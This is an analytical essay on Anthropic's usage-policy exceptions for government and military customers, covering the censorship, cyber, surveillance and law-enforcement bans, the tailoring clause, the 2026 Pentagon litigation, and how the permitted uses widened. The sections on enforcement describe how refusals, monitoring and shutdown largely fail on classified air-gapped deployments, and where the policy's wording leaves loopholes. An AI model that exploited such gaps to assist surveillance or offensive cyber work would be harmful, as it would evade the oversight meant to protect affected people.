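The censorship ban is the shortest of the five and the only one whose text has not changed. In both versions, Anthropic forbids users to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". It is also the only one whose wording is specifically about governments. The clause does not affect a private forum that uses Claude to remove abusive comments under its own rules, because the forum is not acting for a government.

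A ministry would clearly violate the censorship ban if it gave Claude a week of social media posts and asked which ones insult the president, so that it could order their removal. Studying another country's censorship is clearly allowed, since the agency is not trying to suppress anything. For example, an analyst could compare deleted posts with surviving ones to work out what a foreign government is anxious about.

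Anthropic did not define "censor", and the permitted work on foreign influence campaigns produces lists that people can use for censorship. For example, an agency might use Claude to identify 300 accounts run by a foreign intelligence service, then send the list to the social media company, which checks the accounts against its own rules and deletes them. The agency could reasonably say that it only supplied information and that the company made the decision. Critics could answer that companies find it hard to ignore a list from a security agency, and their objection would be stronger if the list included genuine users who happen to agree with the campaign.

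American courts have not settled the matter either. On 26 June 2024, the day of Anthropic's announcement, the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal officials who had urged social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic and elections. The justices found that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so they did not decide whether the officials had violated the right to free speech.

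One way to decide whether the clause applies is to look at the agency's purpose. An agency that asks Claude who runs the accounts is doing intelligence analysis, whatever the company later does as a result. The clause applies if the agency asks Claude to pick out posts it wants the company to delete, because that is identifying specific content for removal. This test works in principle, but the two requests can produce nearly the same list.

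The requirement that the content be "specific" creates a further gap. The clause forbids using Claude to examine content for removal. Asking Claude to write the software for a national internet filter, and then running the filter without Claude, arguably falls outside the clause, although it would be contrary to its evident purpose. *Anthropic launches new Claude service for military and intelligence use*, a June 2025 news report on the exceptions, therefore paraphrased the ban slightly inaccurately as one on "the construction of censorship systems". In November 2026 Anthropic closed a similar gap for surveillance by banning work on surveillance tools, but it did not add a matching ban for censorship tools.

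Anthropic now also exempts "content moderation" from the whole section, as long as it doesn't serve a purpose the section forbids. The exemption covers a city council that wants to remove spam and threats from its own web page, but not the ministry in the earlier example, because removing insults to the president is censorship even if the ministry calls it moderation.

### Cyber operations

Most of the June 2024 policy's rules on hacking were in the section on privacy and identity, as hacking had no section of its own. There, Anthropic barred users from gaining "unauthorized access" to computer systems and from violating the "security, integrity, or availability" of any network or device. Other headings covered attacks on critical infrastructure and the creation of malware (software written to damage or secretly control a computer).

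Anthropic's announcement referred to *malicious* cyber operations, and an agency could argue that the word does not cover an operation that a government has lawfully ordered. In ordinary speech a malicious act is one done out of a wish to harm, while an officer who breaks into a foreign missile program on the President's orders is doing a job. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes a similar distinction by exempting the lawfully authorized activity of American intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

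Security specialists, by contrast, call an intrusion malicious because of what it does to the victim, and American officials routinely apply the term to operations that the Chinese and Russian governments ordered. On this reading, an American operation is also malicious, at least to the network's owner.

The clauses support the second reading. The clause on the security and availability of networks had no exception for people with authority of any kind. The clause on access contained the word "unauthorized" but did not state whose authorization counted. Because Anthropic had announced that "all other restrictions" remained, an agency could not avoid these restrictions by showing that its operation was not malicious. The word "malicious" was probably there to reassure agencies that they could still use Claude to defend their own networks.

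Under the exception, an agency with legal authority for the analysis could use Claude to read files it had stolen from a foreign ministry, but not to steal them.

Reconnaissance falls between reading and stealing. Suppose the agency already has a diagram of the ministry's network, and an analyst asks Claude which machines probably hold the files on a missile program. This is still a question about a foreign organization's activities. The analyst then asks which of those machines run outdated software with known weaknesses. Claude has not entered any of the machines, so in 2024 the agency could have called this analysis too, though the only practical use of the answer is to prepare a break-in.

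Anthropic removed most of this uncertainty with a section it added in September 2025 to deal with malware, cyberattacks and other abuse of more capable models. The version in force since 12 November 2026 forbids users to "discover or exploit vulnerabilities" without the authorization of "the system owner". The ministry owns the system and has not agreed, so the policy forbids the question about outdated software. An order from the President makes no difference, because the President is not the owner. The section also bars hidden remote-access tools that work below a computer's normal security, including altered firmware (the basic software built into a device) and hardware implants. Intelligence agencies are known to use these techniques.

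The section allows security research on systems that the user owns or operates, which leaves one awkward case. An agency can buy a copy of a popular email program, install it on its own server and ask Claude to look for flaws. If Claude finds one, the agency could report it to the manufacturer or keep it secret for a future operation, and the research would look the same either way. Using the flaw against someone else would violate the policy only if Claude took part in that step too.

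Some evidence suggests that agencies kept to defensive uses at first. A source told Axios in October 2025 that government customers were using Claude only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats, at a time when Anthropic was already planning to let some of them go further.

### Domestic surveillance in the announcement and the help article

The help article gives the example that Anthropic "may allow foreign intelligence analysis" for "carefully selected government entities". It says all other restrictions remain, including those on "censorship, domestic surveillance, and malicious cyber operations".

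The article probably dates from the summer of 2024. The June 2025 news report on the exceptions quotes a sentence about tailoring restrictions "to the mission and legal authorities of a government entity". That sentence is close to the tailoring clause but not identical, so it seems to come from the article. The report dates the exceptions to "at least eleven months ago", or about July 2024. The passage on domestic surveillance was certainly in the article by the time of the debate that followed Anthropic's November 2024 partnership with Palantir, a defense software company. Participants in the LessWrong discussion quoted it in the same words in early 2026, and Anthropic still listed the article in its help center in late November 2026. There is no sign that the company has changed the passage.

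The list in the June announcement did not mention surveillance, but it began with the word "including", so it was not complete. The restrictions on surveillance were part of the policy that Anthropic said would remain, so the announcement and the article are consistent. The article is more informative because it indicates which part of the surveillance ban survived.

That was not obvious from the June 2024 policy, which banned tracking any "person" without consent. The clause made no distinction between Americans and foreigners, or between people inside and outside the United States. This is still true for ordinary customers, since the current clause also applies to any "person".

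The distinction between foreign and domestic surveillance comes from the exceptions. To allow foreign intelligence analysis, Anthropic had to lift the ban on tracking for at least some foreigners. "Domestic surveillance" refers to the part of the ban that remained. For an agency with the exception, the ban no longer covered tracking a foreign general but still covered tracking a teacher at home.

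### Who counts as domestic

Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance," and "domestic" can mean several things. If it refers to place, the ban protects everyone inside the country, including a French tourist in New York, but not an American student in Paris. If it refers to nationality, the ban protects the student but not the tourist. It could also refer to the purpose of the surveillance, so that monitoring a foreign spy in Washington would count as foreign intelligence even though it happens inside the country.

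Anthropic's later statements tend to define surveillance by the nationality of its targets. In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic wrote of "mass surveillance of Americans" and of monitoring "U.S. persons at scale". Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, ruled out mass domestic surveillance. These phrases are also narrower than the 2024 texts because they cover only mass surveillance. The general policy protects "a person", so tracking one individual is enough to break it, and the help article does not limit the ban to mass surveillance either. An agency that monitors one journalist is conducting domestic surveillance in the ordinary sense, but not mass surveillance.

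The differences matter when foreign intelligence data include information about a country's own residents, as they often do. Section 702 of FISA, as it stood in 2024, let American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. When a target exchanged messages with someone in the United States, the agencies also received that person's messages to the target.

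Suppose an analyst uses Claude to summarize a foreign arms dealer's emails, some of which are to a cousin in Ohio. This is foreign intelligence analysis because the dealer is the subject and the cousin appears only incidentally. The analyst then searches the whole collection for the cousin's name and asks Claude to describe his friends, travel and political opinions. The agency has collected nothing new, but the analyst is now searching for a U.S. resident and building a profile of him.

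The agency might answer that the search for the cousin is not surveillance. In FISA, "electronic surveillance" means acquiring communications, and searching what the government already holds is a separate step with its own rules. Ordinary customers can't make that argument under the current tracking ban, which covers data they already hold. Anthropic also widened the ban to cover a person's property, online activities and associations. If an agency's contract uses "domestic surveillance" in the same sense, the contract forbids the search even if the Attorney General's procedures allow it.

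Location data from commercial brokers are a harder case for the surveillance ban, because agencies can get them without intercepting anything. Many phone apps record where their users go. Brokers buy these records, combine them and sell them to customers that include government agencies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy.

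Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for every phone seen near a foreign embassy in Washington. It wants to find that country's intelligence officers, so the purpose is foreign intelligence, or at least counterintelligence. But most of the phones belong to commuters and nearby residents. To find the officers, Claude would have to search all the records for phones that are at the embassy during the day and in unusual places in the evening.

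Legal authority for the search does not settle whether Anthropic allows it. If the ban on domestic surveillance depends on the purpose of a search, this one is permitted. If it depends on location, the search is forbidden, since even the officers are inside the United States. If it depends on nationality, Claude could track the officers but would first have to examine the movements of thousands of Americans to find them. A cautious agency would have asked Anthropic before starting the search.

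The agency might make two further arguments under the general policy. The first is that the phone owners consented when they accepted the app's terms. The current policy allows tracking that "individuals have agreed to", and mentions consumer apps in which a user has opted in. But someone who lets a weather app use their location does so to get a forecast, and it would be a stretch to treat this as consent to government analysis. The second is that the records are anonymous, because they contain device numbers instead of names. Anthropic allows anonymized analysis, but it forbids users to identify or locate people from anonymous activity in order to "surveil" them. A phone that spends every night at the same address is easy to connect to a name, and the agency bought the records to make that kind of connection.

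### The law-enforcement clause

The policy's law enforcement rule is separate from its tracking rule, and in 2024 it was stricter. Anthropic banned any official law enforcement application by local, state or national bodies, except the back-office and missing-person work it listed. The ban applied even when no one was under surveillance, so it would have covered a detective using Claude to look for contradictions in a suspect's voluntary statement. Another clause barred using Claude for decisions on matters such as parole and sentencing.

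The limits on police work and surveillance caused friction in 2025. According to *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025), two senior officials told the news site Semafor that Anthropic had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The officials also complained that vague terms let Anthropic interpret its rules broadly and perhaps politically. Anthropic declined to comment.

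The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, because "domestic surveillance" can mean many things. But the refusal is easy to explain from the policy's text, which bans tracking people without their consent. People under investigation seldom consent. Albergotti contrasted this with OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which seems to allow monitoring that the law permits. A source in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* confirmed that agencies were using Claude for national security purposes, including cybersecurity, while the restrictions on domestic surveillance stayed in place.

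Anthropic was rewriting the clause at the time. In its August 2025 summary of the changes, it said the exceptions for back-office and analytical tools had made it hard to tell which uses were allowed. It said the new language "does not change what is allowed or prohibited", and that Anthropic still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring.

The 2024 text banned law enforcement applications in general and then listed exceptions. The current text instead bans particular activities: making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute or sentence someone; monitoring people in investigations; and any application that impairs civil liberties or human rights. It expressly allows legal research by police and courts.

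Some police work has probably become easier to justify as a result. In 2024, translating a robbery victim's statement was an official law enforcement application and not clearly a back-office one. It breaks none of the current clauses, as long as Claude does not also suggest whom to arrest. But searching for missing persons has become harder to justify, because the section no longer expressly permits it, as it did in 2024, and searching someone's phone records tracks a person who has not consented and may be unable to.

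## Anthropic's discretion to tailor terms for each agency

Any of these bans may differ in a particular agency's contract, because Anthropic reserved the power to write separate restrictions for governments in the tailoring clause, a 44-word sentence in the Usage Policy. The clause covers which customers may receive such a contract, what the contract can change, what the new terms must fit, and when Anthropic will agree to them.

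### The wording of the clause

Anthropic offers these contracts to "certain governmental customers". It does not limit them to the United States, national governments or intelligence agencies, so a city health department or a foreign ministry could qualify. Anthropic's June 2024 announcement discussed what AI could do for "elected governments", which suggests that it had democracies in mind, but the clause does not require a government to be elected. The main published rule that could exclude an unfriendly government is elsewhere in the policy and forbids giving access to anyone in a location that Anthropic does not support.

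The words "may" and "certain" mean that no agency has a right to different terms, so Anthropic can turn down an agency that meets every condition.

The contracts can change "use restrictions", meaning the limits on what the customer does with Claude. Anthropic's word "tailor" covers tightening as well as loosening, so an agency might get permission to analyze intercepted messages and, in return, agree to have two analysts check every identification. It is less clear whether the policy's high-risk requirements count as use restrictions, which would matter to a military hospital that wanted to send patients Claude's medical advice without a doctor's review.

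The new terms must fit the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The CIA, for example, has the mission and authority to study foreign armies, while the Department of Agriculture has neither. Anthropic can't permit more than an agency's legal authority allows, but it can permit less. The Pentagon's 2026 demand for any lawful use would have removed that discretion.

Anthropic's test is whether the contract's restrictions and the "applicable safeguards" are "adequate to mitigate" the harms the policy addresses. Mitigating a harm means reducing it, so some risk can remain. Anthropic did not define the safeguards, which could include its own technical measures, a contractor's access controls or the agency's internal rules.

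Suppose a tax authority wants Claude to secretly score taxpayers on how likely they are to cheat. The general policy forbids this, but collecting taxes is the authority's mission, and a statute lets it choose whom to audit. Anthropic might lift the ban on condition that an official reads every flagged return, the scores never leave the audit office and the authority keeps a log. The clause allows such a contract if Anthropic thinks these conditions would make wrongful accusations rare enough, even though the work has nothing to do with intelligence.

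The test applies "in Anthropic's judgment". The company did not promise that this judgment would be reasonable, that a particular official would make it or that anyone would record the reasons. Few people are in a position to challenge the judgment, since the agency has the terms it wanted and a taxpayer whom Claude wrongly flags is not a party to the contract.

### What the clause leaves out

Anthropic did not list the countries or agencies that can receive tailored terms. The clause does not require Anthropic to show a draft to an outside reviewer, such as a legislative committee or an independent board. It also does not require the company to publish the contracts, summaries of them or the number it has signed. People whose messages an agency analyzes with Claude therefore cannot find out which restrictions apply.

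Anthropic discloses more about its verification programs for some cybersecurity and life sciences work, which have names and eligibility criteria. Users in these fields can apply for adjusted real-time safeguards, the automatic filters that block certain outputs. The tailoring clause can change the rules themselves, not just the filters, but the policy describes no way to apply for it.

The clause also doesn't list any bans that Anthropic can never lift. Read literally, it would allow a contract that permitted work on biological weapons. Anthropic could hardly judge any safeguards adequate for that work, but only its own judgment would prevent such a contract.

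Anthropic may have been flexible even about the restrictions it refused to give up in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (March 2026) in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, the company had proposed that it might waive them "in specific circumstances".

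In a declaration to the court, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to "call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception. He understood this as Anthropic claiming a role in approving military operations. Anthropic denied wanting such a role and told the court that it had proposed contract language disclaiming any such authority.

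If Michael's account is right, this would have been an unusual form of tailoring, because Anthropic's June 2024 exceptions settled in advance what an agency could do. A phone call would postpone that decision until a particular operation, when the agency might have only minutes to act and Anthropic would know little about the circumstances.

### An unchanged clause in a longer policy

The clause's wording is the same in the June 2024 policy and the current one, but Anthropic has added to the bans that a contract can lift. This has widened the company's discretion, because an agency now needs its agreement for work that the agency could once justify on its own reading of the rules. For instance, an analyst who gives Claude phone records that a colleague has already collected now clearly needs tailored terms.

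The additions also broaden the test, because Anthropic must consider the harms "addressed by this Usage Policy" and the policy now addresses more of them. For example, an agency that wanted to secretly fund foreign newspapers would have to persuade Anthropic that its safeguards dealt with the harm of hidden sponsorship.

How a new ban affects an agency that already has tailored terms depends on how those terms are written. If the contract lists permitted uses and otherwise leaves the general policy in place, the ban will eventually apply to everything not on the list, but it will not apply at all if the contract replaces the policy with a complete set of rules. Anthropic calls the Pentagon's terms an "addendum" to the Usage Policy, which suggests that the general policy remains in force. Even then, the ban may not take effect until the agency's next order, as under Carahsoft's federal terms.

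In its newer policy, Anthropic describes the Universal Usage Standards as prohibitions that "apply to all users and use cases". This is misleading if read alone, because a clause several paragraphs later makes an exception for government customers with tailored terms.

### Whether the kept bans apply to every contract

Because the clause does not protect any specific ban, readers have looked to the help article for firmer limits. There, Anthropic gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use it may allow and says all other use restrictions remain, including the five bans it kept. Participants in the early 2026 LessWrong discussion disagreed about how much this assurance covers.

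One participant argued that it covers only the arrangement in the example, and that other secret agreements could lift other bans. The participant compared it to a man saying that, for example, he does not beat his wife on Wednesdays, which leaves open whether he beats her on other days. The participant also pointed out that Anthropic was describing only two limits as "red lines" in its talks with the Pentagon, and inferred that the company would give up other restrictions, apparently including the one on disinformation.

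The reply was that the article expressly applies the listed bans even to government entities that receive exceptions. On this view, refusing to cross two lines does not mean accepting every use that stops short of them.

Grammatically, the participant who stressed "for example" has the better case. The remaining restrictions are the "other" ones, which most naturally means those Anthropic does not need to lift for foreign intelligence analysis, so the sentence about them completes the example. If that sentence described every exception Anthropic might grant, foreign intelligence analysis would be the only permitted use, not an example of one.

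But it would be odd for Anthropic to publish a list of the bans it was keeping if it were lifting them in other contracts. Most readers would take the list as reassurance about government customers in general, and Anthropic probably intended it that way.

The June 2024 announcement is easier to interpret because "for example" appears in a different place. Anthropic presented the exceptions as an example of how it was adapting its service agreements, and other adaptations could concern matters such as liability. It described the exceptions as one set, explained what they allowed, and said all other restrictions remained. Those restrictions therefore seem to have applied to every agency that had an exception in June 2024. However, Anthropic was describing its contracts at the time and did not promise to write all later ones the same way.

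Later evidence shows that it did not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) describes the usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners, the companies whose systems it uses to access Claude, had accepted as of January 2026. That policy permitted offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection" as well as foreign intelligence analysis.

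The policy had lifted one of the bans that were supposed to stay in place, unless "malicious" excludes any operation that a government lawfully orders. Collection also goes beyond the example in the help article, which mentions only analysis. Anthropic has apparently left the article unchanged, so the article cannot be a complete account of what government customers may do.

None of this shows that Anthropic allowed disinformation. The court introduced its list of permitted activities with "including", so there may be others, but it did not mention deceptive campaigns. The argument from red lines is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on an offer made in talks that failed. Anthropic did agree during the negotiations to drop most of its restrictions, as the LessWrong participant had predicted, but the two sides never completed that deal. The offer is therefore evidence only of what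 Anthropic would have accepted, and not of what any agency was allowed to do.

### What the filings reveal about the Pentagon's terms

The lawsuit has produced the most detailed public account of tailored terms. In its March order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted an Anthropic declaration saying that the terms in place since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 had "imposed broad restrictions that would have prohibited" mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The wording suggests that the addendum covered the two uses in general language without naming them, as the June 2024 policy did. If so, both sides had a reason to want clearer text once they began to disagree.

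The Pentagon objected to having a supplier set such limits at all. In the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, Michael complained about terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". That description is fair, but it would fit almost any usage policy, because a restriction that only repeated the law would add little.

Michael also relied on the existing terms. According to the memorandum, Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in "warfighting systems" during active military operations, although the company's contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor clearly permitted it. If Michael read the contract correctly, Anthropic had by then also relaxed its ban on the use of weapons for at least some military systems. This is weaker evidence than the court's finding on cyber operations, because the contract is not public and Michael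 was arguing a case.

The reference to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government, shows another way practice departed from the clause, which provides for contracts with "governmental customers". Intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a private company, while Anthropic's first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office came in 2025, according to Anthropic's complaint. Anthropic apparently tailored terms to the agency's mission even when a contractor accepted them. It could probably do this, since it can amend any commercial contract by agreement, but the arrangement makes the terms harder to enforce.

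### Enforcing tailored terms

Anthropic can enforce its policy through the contract, the model's refusals and usage monitoring. The court filings show that all three are weaker when the Pentagon uses Claude Gov on a classified network.

| | Ordinary commercial customer | Pentagon user on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The general Usage Policy | An addendum with fewer restrictions |
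| Refusals | Anthropic trains the model to decline many harmful requests | The model declines fewer requests |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes block it | A safeguard records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything |
| Ending access | Anthropic can suspend or terminate it | Anthropic cannot shut down a model already in place |

#### Contract remedies

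Anthropic's *Commercial terms* require both the customer and its users to comply with the Usage Policy. When Anthropic supplies an agency through a contractor, the contractor is the customer and the agency's staff are its users. If an agency analyst breaks a ban tailored to the agency, Anthropic's claim is against the contractor. The contractor depends on the agency for business, so it has little reason to investigate the agency. Suspending the contractor could also cut off other, compliant agencies.

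A suspension would be difficult to carry out. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that once Claude is running on an air-gapped classified system, which has no connection to outside networks, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Anthropic could end the contract and refuse to supply newer models, but the agency or the contractor would have to remove the old one. If they refused, Anthropic would have to sue over events that the government would probably treat as secret.

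Under the June 2024 policy, Anthropic could restrict access if it learned that a customer had violated the rules. It now needs only to "suspect" a violation. This change helps little on a network where Anthropic sees nothing that could make it suspicious.

#### The model's refusals

Refusals are useful on a closed network because they work without an outside observer. But they come from training, and a contract's terms do not automatically change them. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians, such as those about military operations or threat analysis. If several agencies use the same model under different terms, the model may help one agency with a task that only another agency's contract permits.

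A model also lacks facts that decide whether a use is allowed. Suppose an analyst asks it to summarize a year of one person's phone records. This is foreign intelligence analysis if the person is a foreign general abroad, but domestic surveillance if the person is a nurse in Ohio. The records may contain only phone numbers and call times, so the model may not be able to tell which it is.

Refusals can also block work that Anthropic is willing to allow. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic told the court that it had worked with the government and outside partners to allow use "appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise". The phrase resembles the tailoring clause, though the obstacle was the model rather than a contract. A tailored contract may therefore be of little use to an agency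 unless Anthropic also adjusts the model or its filters.

These adjustments are slow on the Pentagon's systems. A deployed model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a replacement. If Anthropic and an agency agreed on stricter terms halfway through a contract, the old model would keep accepting the same requests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it, so the Pentagon can find unwanted refusals before it relies on the model.

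#### Monitoring on classified networks

Monitoring could catch violations that the model does not refuse. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit" on the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, one that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Presumably the agency or the platform's operator can see the risk scores, which would make the scores a tool for the government's own oversight.

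Anthropic had a strong interest in stressing its lack of access, because the Pentagon had claimed it could sabotage its models. But the government did not rebut the evidence. At a hearing in March 2026, the government's lawyer knew of no way for Anthropic to alter a model without the Pentagon's consent, although an audit was under way. By August the court described Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

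Anthropic took the same position in a parallel case before a federal appeals court in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company denied having visibility into the Pentagon's use or a "kill switch". The court ruled for the Pentagon in September, reasoning that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

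The lack of monitoring affects a lot of government work. In February 2026 Amodei described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the Pentagon and other national security agencies. However, Anthropic's ordinary safeguards could apply when an agency uses the commercial service on an unclassified network.

If Anthropic cannot watch how an agency uses Claude, the "applicable safeguards" in the tailoring clause are mainly the model's training and the agency's own controls, such as its lawyers, its inspector general and its rules on who may search which data. In judging these safeguards adequate, Anthropic is largely judging that the agency will police itself.

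Anthropic can still learn about a use from the people involved, or ask them about it. Michael's complaint about "warfighting systems" referred to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company supplying software for Pentagon operations. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's reliability at the task. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. The Pentagon still cited the comment as one reason to treat Anthropic as a security risk, which could discourage suppliers from asking such questions.

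## How the permitted uses widened between 2024 and 2026

In June 2024 the government exceptions covered only foreign intelligence analysis, and only with ASL-2 models. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and Anthropic was prepared to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

Anthropic announced few of these changes as they happened. Outsiders know about them from a leak to Axios about plans, court filings about contract terms, and public statements by Amodei, mostly about what agencies were doing. A leaked plan may never have made it into a contract, and agencies may not have used every permission their contracts gave them.

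### What became of the ASL-2 limit

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), the protections were meant to make the model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards) and less able to help develop weapons of mass destruction. On a literal reading of the 2024 announcement, an agency could not use Opus 4 under the exceptions, but it could still use the model for anything the general policy allowed.

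At first the limit would have had little effect on agencies, because Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on the same day. But Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and the later Opus models all had ASL-3 protections. An agency that kept to the limit would have fallen further and further behind ordinary commercial customers in the models it could use.

Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn the limit publicly. In late November 2026, the June 2024 announcement still included the sentence that begins "At present". Neither Anthropic's 2026 complaint against the Pentagon nor the court's summary of the Pentagon's terms mentions a safety level, but there was little reason to include one in either document.

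Claude Gov offers indirect evidence. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025, when Anthropic had not yet placed any model above ASL-2, so the first version must have been within the limit. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's complaint, senior officials were saying that rival models "are just behind" in specialized government work. They were unlikely to be praising a model almost a year old, though Claude's deep integration into the Pentagon's software could explain part of the lead.

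The National Security Agency (NSA) was starting to deploy Mythos, according to news reports from April 2026 that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited in its August ruling. Anthropic had initially offered this new model, which was far more capable than the ASL-2 models of 2024, to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. But the NSA may have used Mythos to find flaws in American software, a use that would not have required an exception.

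The most likely explanation is that Anthropic dropped or replaced the limit in its contracts without announcing it. The words "at present" allowed the company to do so. But no public document confirms this explanation, and the only published statement on the subject still contradicts it.

### Claude Gov and the agreements of 2025

On 6 June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security customers working in classified environments. Agencies were already using the models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025).

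In its complaint, Anthropic described the models as better at handling classified information, more proficient in important languages and able to analyze cybersecurity data in more sophisticated ways. These improvements would all help with intelligence analysis, so the launch is not evidence that Anthropic had already widened the permitted uses.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under its agreement, Anthropic was to help the Pentagon identify possible uses and eventually design a prototype. Public descriptions of the agreement do not list the permitted uses.

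When Anthropic announced the agreement, it also said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was making Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff. Anthropic expected this to support research on energy, materials and nuclear deterrence. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, and weapons design was among the uses that Anthropic had continued to ban in 2024. Deterrence research includes policy studies as well as the physics of aging warheads, so the laboratory could have done a lot of it with Claude without breaking the ban. Whether the laboratory had tailored terms is not public.

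### The four extensions planned in October 2025

In October 2025 a single unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic planned to expand its national security policies in four ways. The source said the company had been considering the changes for months, as AI models across the industry became more capable and reliable. Anthropic's spokesperson did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

**Cyber operations.** Customers such as the Pentagon would be able to use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations as long as a person stayed involved in the decisions. At least the main part of this extension took effect, since the Pentagon's terms permitted offensive cyber operations by January 2026. If agencies were still limited to defensive work in October, as the source said, Anthropic made the change within about three months.

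The public filings do not make clear whether the contract still required a human in the loop. The court's summary does not mention such a condition, and the complaint describes Claude "autonomously" completing software projects related to offensive and defensive cyber operations. That description does not rule out a human in the loop, because a model can write an intrusion tool by itself while an officer decides whether to launch it.

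Anthropic probably began allowing Claude to make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyze it, which the 2024 wording did not clearly cover. No public document confirms this change, but Amodei listed operational planning among Claude's uses in February 2026, and it is hard to help plan an operation without making recommendations.

Customers would be able to generate military content, such as war game scenarios and training documents. This change was smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic had already suggested "realistic training scenarios" as a government use in June 2024. But war games have to describe attacks in some detail, so an agency might have worried about breaking the general policy's rules on violence. Amodei's February list includes "modeling and simulation", which fits war games but would equally fit a study of how quickly aircraft parts wear out.

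Anthropic would offer sandboxes, isolated test systems in which customers could explore possible future uses. Axios reported that Anthropic had previously restricted this. There is no public evidence that Anthropic provided the sandboxes, although the July 2025 agreement had a similar purpose.

The four extensions did not include intelligence collection, but by January 2026 the Pentagon's terms permitted "certain" kinds of it. The source may not have known about this permission, or Anthropic may have added it later. The court did not specify which kinds were permitted. They could range from sorting intercepts as they arrive to suggesting whose phone to tap.

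### Amodei's statement of February 2026

On 26 February 2026 Amodei published a statement rejecting the Pentagon's demand to be allowed any lawful use of Claude. He wrote that the Pentagon and other national security agencies were using Claude for "intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, cyber operations, and more". This is good evidence of actual use, since a chief executive would be unlikely to boast of work that the company's contracts prohibited. Anthropic repeated the list in a statement the following week and described the work as support for "frontline warfighters".

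Operational planning is the largest departure from 2024. In June 2024, Anthropic presented early warning of military activity as a chance for diplomacy, whereas operational planners prepare for military activity by their own side. They decide which units will take part, how those units will get there, when they will act and what supplies they will need. Because scheduling fuel deliveries is also operational planning, the list alone does not prove that Claude helped plan strikes.

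Amodei named mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons as two uses that Anthropic would not allow. He described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets. The exclusion does not cover partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, which he called vital to defending democracy.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. If it had, Anthropic would have been helping to develop weapons, which the 2024 announcement ruled out for every agency. NBC News reported on 25 February that Anthropic would let the military use its systems for missile defense, and Anthropic cited that report in its complaint. Missile defense could mean helping to operate interceptor missiles, which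 are weapons.

According to Amodei, the two excluded uses had never been part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon. The California court agreed that the Pentagon's terms had always prohibited both. The federal appeals court in Washington gave a similar account in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept these two prohibitions.

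The contracts of January 2026 must have contained other restrictions besides these. During the negotiations Anthropic offered to give up most of its restrictions, so it could not already have dropped them. The version with only two exclusions was the one Anthropic hoped to sign.

### Listed permissions and listed exclusions

In the 2024 statement, "exceptions" meant things an agency could do despite a general ban, but when Amodei wrote of "these two exceptions" in 2026, most uses were allowed and he meant the two that the Pentagon was denied.

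Under the 2024 arrangement, any use the contract doesn't list is subject to the general Usage Policy, including all its bans. The arrangement Anthropic offered in 2026 let the Pentagon go ahead with an unlisted use as long as it was lawful.

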